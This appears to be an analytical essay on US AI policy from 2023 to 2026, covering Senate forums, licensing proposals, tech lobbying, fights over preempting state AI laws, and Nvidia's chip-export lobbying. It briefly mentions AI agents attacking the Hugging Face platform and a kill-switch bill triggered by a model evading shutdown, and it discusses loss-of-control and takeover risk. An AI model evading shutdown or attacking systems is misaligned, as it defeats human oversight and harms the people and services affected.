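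*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) splits an AI takeover within 100 years into three steps. Ng, a computer scientist whose fund invests in AI start-ups, put the chance that a leading system would adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems would fail to expose or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it would obtain the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than 1 in 10 million.

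Ng called the estimate hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. The last two numbers matter most, because a system capable enough to attempt the first step might also be good at the others. If those two numbers were each one in two, the estimate would be 1 in 4,000. Ng's method at least lets two people see where they disagree, which a single figure for p(doom) does not.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer called for enforceable guardrails and federal support for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He expected committees to start writing bills in early 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Rounds mentioned "five or six" bills but wouldn't name them. By late December, Schumer was calling a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious", Fortune (2023) reported.

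### The framework, the roadmap and the House report

On 16 April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, sent Schumer's group the most specific plan, a framework for licensing frontier models. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would cover only models that are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

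Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would verify the identity of big customers and report them. A developer would notify the government before training a covered model and get a licence before releasing it. Developers could release low-risk models openly, but could offer riskier ones only to vetted customers or for limited public use.

The licence would depend solely on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, describes these dangers as misuse by foreign adversaries, terrorists and other bad actors. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the effort but asked the senators to add loss of control, which could be catastrophic even when the people using a system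 mean well. The most developed proposal of the period therefore left out the danger that most worries many of the people who warn of extinction.

The senators also hadn't settled who would issue the licences. Their options were a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. In December 2024, they and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have given the job to an office within Commerce. The bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

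Schumer's group published its own roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. It proposed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. On catastrophic risk, the four senators mostly asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before release, to define artificial general intelligence, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The roadmap contained no licensing requirement or bill text.

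A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published a report with 89 recommendations in December 2024. Its members favoured small steps and regulation by existing agencies, sector by sector. No chapter was devoted to extinction or catastrophic risk, though one on open models considered whether such models might help people make weapons. The report came out too late for that Congress to act on it.

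### The 2024 industry campaign

Between the framework and the roadmap, Politico reported that a new set of lobbyists was gaining influence in Washington. It described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told members of Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity, that talk of existential danger was exaggerated, and that strict safety rules would let China take the lead from the United States.

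A plan like Romney's could have hurt each company's business. Meta gave its models away, and a licensing requirement might have stopped it from doing so. Nvidia made the chips whose buyers the senators wanted to track. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, many of which build on free models. Axios (2024) reported that the firm first registered to lobby in the third quarter of 2023 and disclosed spending $120,000. Its co-founder was meeting lawmakers and White House officials early the next year, according to the same report.

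Politico credited the campaign with making key lawmakers back away from their more alarmed statements. One was Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about the risks, which did not include "an army of evil robots". The timing is some evidence that the campaign influenced him, but Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and once ran a video game company, so he could have formed these views without IBM.

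Young told Politico that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models. At the December forum, he had told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, described his work as "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress wanted to learn. His description fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help for willing offices.

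The campaign probably made licensing less respectable. It gave members a reason to oppose licensing, and the China argument appealed to people who had no view about extinction. It is much less clear how much of the change the campaign caused. In December, before most of the reported lobbying, Schumer heard less alarm than he had expected, and Politico's account does not show that lobbyists got a licensing requirement removed from the roadmap. An earlier draft that included one would be far better evidence.

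### Ted Lieu's changes of position

In January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California wrote in the New York Times that AI freaked him out, and in May he signed the statement on extinction. But his main bill that year, introduced with two colleagues, would only have created a commission to study how to regulate AI.

By the time of Politico's 2024 article, Lieu was co-chair of the House task force and unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. He said that being scared of them wasn't enough, and that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

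Politico presented this as a sign of the lobbying campaign's success, but there are at least two other explanations. Lieu now shared a task force with Obernolte in a Republican-controlled House, and could recommend little that Obernolte opposed. He may also have meant what he said, since no AI system had yet done anything close to catastrophic. The objection was fair against Altman's vague testimony but weaker against the Romney framework, which named four harms.

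On 23 July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, in general, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps. Possible triggers include a model evading shutdown, at least ten deaths, or $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

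The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu is dated 13 July. OpenAI disclosed its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face later, two days before the bill, so the disclosure can't have prompted the drafting, although it gave Lieu a much better argument. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) also pointed to 12 June, when the Commerce Department used an export rule in a way that took Anthropic's two strongest models offline. He complained that officials had improvised with a trade law because they had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown.

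Lieu also had a political incentive. He cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, and a week before the bill he criticised House Republican leaders for passing no guardrails. Several advocacy groups backed the bill and may have helped him with it. Company lobbying explains his move towards regulation least well, because the companies' spending was at or near record levels at the time.

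Lieu's two later positions also differ less than they appear to. In 2024 he asked for an example of a specific harm, and by 2026 he had examples. His 2026 bill doesn't require government approval before a release, and he defends it by citing "catastrophic harm" without mentioning extinction. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI endorsed the bill but added that more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

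### The charge that warnings serve the leading companies

Critics of licensing thought Altman wanted it because it would protect large AI companies from competition. Ng told the senators that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In May 2024 two partners at Andreessen Horowitz wrote in the Wall Street Journal that large companies were trying to control new technologies through regulation, as Axios (2024) reported. They also complained that the leading developers had too many seats on a federal AI safety board. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, who had no start-ups to protect, similarly argued that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it, in remarks quoted by The New American, a conservative magazine.

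The economic argument is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over far more revenue. The effect depends largely on who has to comply. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly every start-up from needing a licence, though licensing could still hurt those that rely on free models from Meta.

The charge is weaker as an account of motives. It doesn't fit the professors who signed the extinction statement, and President Trump asked in September 2026 why any industry's leaders would seek rules that could ruin them. OpenAI also dropped the idea of licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Perhaps he had wanted a barrier against competitors in 2023 and no longer needed one, or had asked for something he never expected to get. Either way,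 his motives are a reason to examine the details of a licensing bill, but they are almost no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

### The funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would steer Washington towards long-term risks and away from present harms, according to Fortune (2023). The article also stressed the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

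The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical skills and places them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the fellows' work to their host offices. An unnamed source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of the apocalyptic arguments and have published essays against them.

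By 2025 the argument had moved to chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that nine fellows had been placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reported that Horizon received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from another Moskovitz organisation. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest in which the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

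Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that fellows were shaping the Biden administration's policy to benefit their funders. The 2026 version of this complaint is about Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added records on Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

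The records confirm the funding and the placements, and a fellow inside an office has better access than any lobbyist, which is a good reason to disclose who pays. But the records are weak evidence of influence, as a list of industry meetings would be, because donors choose causes that already match their views and offices choose their fellows. "The AI industry" is also too broad a term for who gains, since export limits reduce Nvidia's sales. No one has tied a fellow to a particular clause in a bill on extinction risk, and fellows in congressional offices did not get a licensing law passed.

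### Why no law passed

Timing was an obstacle. A fight over the House speakership and a near-shutdown of the government held up legislation in late 2023, and the roadmap came out less than six months before a presidential election. Time was short again two years later. Senator Maria Cantwell told Semafor "It's June" when asked in June 2026 whether Congress could pass an AI law that year.

Still, Congress does pass some technology bills. In April 2024, eight days after the Romney framework appeared, President Biden signed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. Congressional leaders had attached it to a foreign aid package. ByteDance had lobbied hard, spending a record $3.8 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone. But members agreed on both the threat and the remedy, and ByteDance had few allies in Washington.

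There was no such agreement on AI. Altman wanted licences, IBM wanted rules for uses, and Ng wanted transparency and funding for agencies to study the risks. The Senate's experts couldn't agree on whether there was any danger of extinction. I doubt any amount of floor time would have produced a law in 2024.

Even broad agreement might not have been enough to pass a law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal brought up at Altman's hearing, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but died in the House. The same month, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on AI in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. It never reached the Senate floor. Thune and Klobuchar were revising it with Cruz in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

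Lobbying may also have contributed to those failures, since Meta and other technology companies opposed the children's bill. But no bill on extinction risk was close enough to passage for the companies to stop. The Romney group had no bill text until December 2024, and Schumer's group never wrote any. In these two years, the companies more likely influenced what members were willing to propose, especially by making a licence for frontier models look like a bad idea before anyone had to vote on one.

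## The failed attempts to bar states from regulating AI

Congress has not passed a law on the risks of frontier AI, so the only binding American safety rules written for frontier developers come from the states. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of large, advanced models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack or a large-scale hack. Illinois legislators sent their governor a similar bill in 2026 that would also require an independent auditor to check whether companies follow their own policies. Planning against an engineered pathogen addresses one of the ways AI could cause extinction, although the catastrophes these laws describe fall well short of that. The nearest federal equivalent is a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the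 White House in September 2026. President Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A federal ban on state AI laws would therefore leave frontier developers with no binding safety rules unless Congress passed replacements. Republican leaders tried to pass such a ban twice in 2025, with strong support from the largest technology companies, and failed both times.

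### The moratorium in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025, House Republicans added one to the budget reconciliation bill that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda, and the House passed the bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would have affected nearly 100 state laws, and almost 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state laws, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented.

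Provisions in a reconciliation bill have to affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version, released on 5 June, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. This helped with the budget rule but created new opposition. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that advocacy groups had warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme. Some Republican senators disliked the threat to the grants, and some thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping.

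Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the unauthorised use of a person's name or likeness. She accepted the compromise partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

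But the exemption covered only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains that critics called this wording vague and likely to cause a wave of lawsuits. That same night LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups got the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. A letter from 130 organisations made a similar argument about child-safety laws, and IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that the letter prompted her reversal. The conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis were also reportedly calling her office. Cruz would not remove the clause, and Blackburn abandoned the deal.

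She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, then offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz in favour. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it because he was opposing every amendment on principle, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to delete the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once the ban was certain to lose, senators had little reason to vote to keep it. According to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), the ban began with the support of the White House and the leaders of both chambers, and seemed likely to pass until shortly before the final vote.

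### Supporters and opponents

The moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril also supported it (Bellan, *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill*, 2025). So did the Consumer Technology Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Meta-backed American Edge Project. They argued that companies, especially start-ups, could not cope with dozens of conflicting state laws, and that China would benefit. A few technology companies opposed it.

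Opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Labor unions, faith groups, the conservative Heritage Foundation and more than 100 organisations that campaign for consumers and children also opposed it. Musicians and other performers were particularly concerned about Tennessee's protections for artists against AI imitations, and Blackburn took up their cause.

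Few of these groups could match Meta's lobbying budget, but they had advocates who were more persuasive to Republicans. Many Republican senators probably paid more attention to their own governor than to a trade association, and Bannon's listeners already distrusted large technology companies. Cruz complained on the Senate floor that the result would please "radical left-wing groups", but 17 Republican governors were on the same side, which made the opposition hard to portray as left-wing.

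Trump's silence may also have made a difference. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, backed the moratorium in public, but the president never said anything specific about it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. A demand from Trump might have held the few Republican votes that mattered, so the vote is weak evidence of how much influence the companies had compared with their opponents.

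### What the AI safety groups contributed

Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, which all work on AI safety, with building the coalition and helping to change Blackburn's mind. The evidence for LawAI's influence is fairly good, since its analysis appeared after the deal, undercut her reason for accepting it, and reached Senate leaders on the day she backed out. Bannon's colleagues say his show persuaded her, and the 130 organisations can also plausibly claim some credit. These accounts are compatible, because the callers needed an argument, and the lawyers' argument had to reach Blackburn through someone she would listen to. Everyone involved also has an incentive to claim credit for the win.

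Concern about extinction does not appear to have changed any votes. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Other Republican dissenters talked about deepfake videos, jobs and the rights of states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to the safety groups' argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

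The weekend compromise is better evidence than any of these statements, because it shows what Blackburn was willing to give up. It made exceptions for child safety and performers, but none for catastrophic risk. She accepted the compromise, and changed her mind only when she learned that the exceptions she had asked for might not work.

Transformer judged that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. That seems plausible for July 2025, when most opponents of the broader moratorium would not have opposed this one. Passage seems less likely now. The Illinois bill on catastrophe prevention drew nearly unanimous support in the legislature, so Republicans there were willing to vote for the kind of rule that such a moratorium would block.

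### The case for uniform rules

The argument about conflicting laws had some substance. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 panel at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He said small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

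The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its economist expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is more a forecast of economic growth than a measure of what companies spend to comply with state laws.

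Opponents reply that companies in other industries already deal with different rules in different places, and that states can try out policies while Congress does nothing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said on the same panel that even a three-year ban would be "a lifetime in AI".

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety laws than for most AI laws. Frontier safety laws apply to a small number of rich companies, and Illinois copied much of its bill from California and New York. If a company already has a catastrophe protocol for one state, complying with another state's law should not be very expensive, though separate audits and reporting deadlines would add some cost.

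Yet federal rules make the most sense for extinction risk. A dangerous model trained in Texas would threaten people in every other state, and states have neither intelligence agencies nor the power to negotiate with China. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Both could accept some kind of national standard, but under the 2025 moratorium states would have given up their laws without getting one in return.

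### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

House Republican leaders tried again to pass the ban in November 2025, through the annual defense authorization bill. Trump now publicly asked for a single federal standard, so his earlier silence cannot explain the second defeat. Attorneys general of both parties still opposed the ban. Those of Idaho, Indiana, Louisiana and South Carolina signed a letter to Congress with those of California and New York, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office. The leaders gave up in early December, and the final bill did not include the ban. They settled the matter in negotiations without a recorded vote, so it is hard to tell how much the governors and attorneys general mattered and how much the leaders just did not want to delay a military bill.

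On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold some federal money from them, and look for existing federal powers that might override those laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets deadlines for most of these tasks. It couldn't repeal the state laws, which stay in force unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains.

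| Instruction | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by May |
| Notice barring listed states from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Not issued by 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
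| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not started by May |
| Recommendation to Congress for a preemption law | None | Published on 20 March |

The order says that the recommended law should not override state rules on child safety, data centres or governments' own use of AI, but it includes no such exemption for rules on catastrophic risk. Two of its instructions could affect the state frontier laws, which rely heavily on making companies disclose what they do. The Commerce Department must flag laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a national disclosure standard from the FCC could override state ones. In March 2026, two Republican members of Congress wrote to the administration asking it to target New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, according to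 S&P Global.

### Enforcement of the order

So far the Justice Department has challenged Colorado instead. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an AI system disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Winning on that ground would have helped little against New York, because a rule about preventing biological attacks does not sort people by race or sex.

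Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled, so the lawsuits produced no court victory. They may still have influenced the new version, which EPIC complained dropped many important safety and testing requirements, but the state may have had its own reasons for the rewrite. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission's July proposal still used the Colorado law as its example.

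An Associated Press article carried by ABC News in June said the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order in court, which is right only if the Colorado case doesn't count. The department's announcement of that case did not mention the new task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, but the order called for suing over state AI laws. In November the department formed another task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). How it will work with the first one is unclear.

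The threat to withhold money is also unresolved. About $21 billion in broadband funds remained unspent in September 2026, but states still did not know how they could use the money for anything other than building networks. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter in which a bipartisan group of senators demanded the missing guidance. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting. A state with that much to lose might well hesitate to pass an AI law, even if the administration never publishes its list.

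Most states do not seem to have hesitated much. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of Schruers's association. By late November no court had accepted the administration's theories and Congress had not passed a preemption law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

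### The March 2026 framework

The four-page recommendation to Congress would let states keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and let local authorities decide where data centres go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The recommendation would also bar states from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

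For extinction risk, these two restrictions matter more than everything the framework leaves to the states. Rules about how a company tests and secures a model regulate development, so under the framework Illinois probably could not require a company to have a plan for keeping its models under control, though it could punish the company if its chatbot defrauded a customer.

The child-safety provisions were a response to the 2025 defeat. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told the Associated Press (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, that the framework looked like an attempt to build a larger coalition. Blackburn called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the discussion. Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying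 to Enact Federal Preemption*. Combining the two was a sensible way to divide the earlier opposition, because child-safety groups would get a law they wanted while AI safety groups were offered nothing.

It still needed Democratic votes in the Senate and did not get them. A House bill introduced in July is narrower and pairs limits on state laws with federal duties for frontier developers. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes a ban without federal rules much less likely.

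### Blocking a ban and passing a law

Advocates can reasonably conclude from 2025 that a broad coalition that includes Republican governors can beat the largest technology companies on something those companies badly want. Research on lobbying predicts this result for a fight this public, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that proposed laws usually fail. That explanation fits the defense bill best, because supporters had to get the ban added to the bill, while opponents only had to keep it out.

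Opponents of the ban faced a harder task with the budget bill than in an ordinary fight to block legislation. The ban was already in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass, and it would have become law if nobody had removed it. Opponents could not win by delay, so they had to assemble a Senate majority. Their success weakens the objection that they won only because of inertia.

Passing a safety law would be harder still. The 2025 coalition had to agree only that states should keep the power to regulate AI. A musician worried about voice cloning and a researcher worried about extinction could support the same amendment without agreeing on what any state should do. To pass a safety law, the coalition would have to agree on which companies to cover, what those companies must do, and who would enforce the law, and then win 60 votes in the Senate.

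Some evidence suggests that part of the coalition against the moratorium would also support new federal law, which the coalition never requested in 2025. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general of both parties asked Congress to establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Forty had opposed the moratorium, but the drop may mean little because different letters circulate to different people. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who fought the moratorium, likewise told the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce.

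Defeating the ban on state regulation had drawbacks for some of the groups involved. After Blackburn broke the deal, IAPP reported that leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees were frustrated and that her children's safety bill had become much less likely to advance. Companies can still lobby against each state bill separately, with fewer reporters and national advocacy groups watching. State legislators have retreated from broader AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed earlier ones as too hard on the industry.

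## Nvidia and the bills to restrict chip exports

In December 2025, the negotiators who kept the ban on state AI laws out of the defense bill also dropped a limit on chip exports that Nvidia opposed. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put different limits into the next defense bill. Members of both parties supported the limits in both years, so the case is a fairly good test of how much one company can affect a popular measure.

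Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A government can stop chips at a border far more easily than it can stop software. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk favour export controls for these reasons. Controls could reduce the number of developers able to build the most dangerous systems, and a way to locate chips might someday help countries check that others are following an agreement on AI.

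Most members back the controls because of China. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for video games, but that these chips were about "the future of military warfare" (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the AI safety groups that fought the moratorium, endorsed the 2026 bills purely as a way to stay ahead of China (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

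### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters said this would ease shortages at home, according to a policy note from the bank UBS.

By September 2025 the measure was in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee chair attaches to the defense bill. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that David Sacks of the White House was urging Senate Republicans to remove the measure. The administration feared that the measure would undermine a strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. The Senate passed it anyway in October, according to Newsmax's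 *GOP Rift* (2026).

By 20 November, White House officials were asking House members to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Longport's *Jensen Huang successfully lobbied*, which relies on other outlets' unnamed sources, says Sacks's side called Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Fortune (2025) reported that on 3 December Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out.

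The White House had already opposed the measure for more than two months when Huang met with Trump. If Huang's access to Trump affected the result, it probably did so before that meeting, though TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* comes close to crediting the meeting itself.

That December the administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump said the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds.

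Something like the GAIN AI Act survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which required outside review and tied sales in China to sales to American customers. Senator Jim Banks claims in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted his bill's core principles. He has an interest in claiming a partial win, but the link to American sales does resemble his idea. The rule still gave Banks less than a law would have, because an administration can change a rule without asking Congress.

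### How Nvidia won the first round

Nvidia could exert influence through its lobbyists in Congress, Huang's access to the president, and its argument that export limits would reduce American companies' market share. Lobbying Congress was not enough by itself, since the Senate passed the measure. At a hearing a year later, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill. That is roughly what the company spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it must have spent less on this one bill.

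The White House probably made the difference. Its officials contacted the House leaders who could drop the provision in private, so no member had to vote against a popular limit on China. Trump failed to get the ban on state AI laws added in the same negotiations, so presidential pressure was apparently more useful for removing provisions from the defense bill than for adding them.

It is harder to tell whether Huang changed administration officials' minds. They already wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, so he may have been encouraging people who agreed with him. The government's share of H200 sales gave Trump another reason to allow them. Huang's access and the market-share argument probably reinforced each other, because officials who accepted the argument had a reason to act on his request.

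### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang said he supported export controls but that the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than an earlier set of Biden administration chip limits. The economic argument against restrictions is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can use the money to improve their products. Supporters of the H200 policy argue that strict licences can protect security without giving up the market to those competitors.

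This argument is serious when applied to chips that Chinese companies can nearly match. It is weaker for Nvidia's best chips, because customers can't easily switch without a good substitute. The MATCH Act, one of the 2026 bills, was partly a response to this argument. The bill would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to replace Nvidia.

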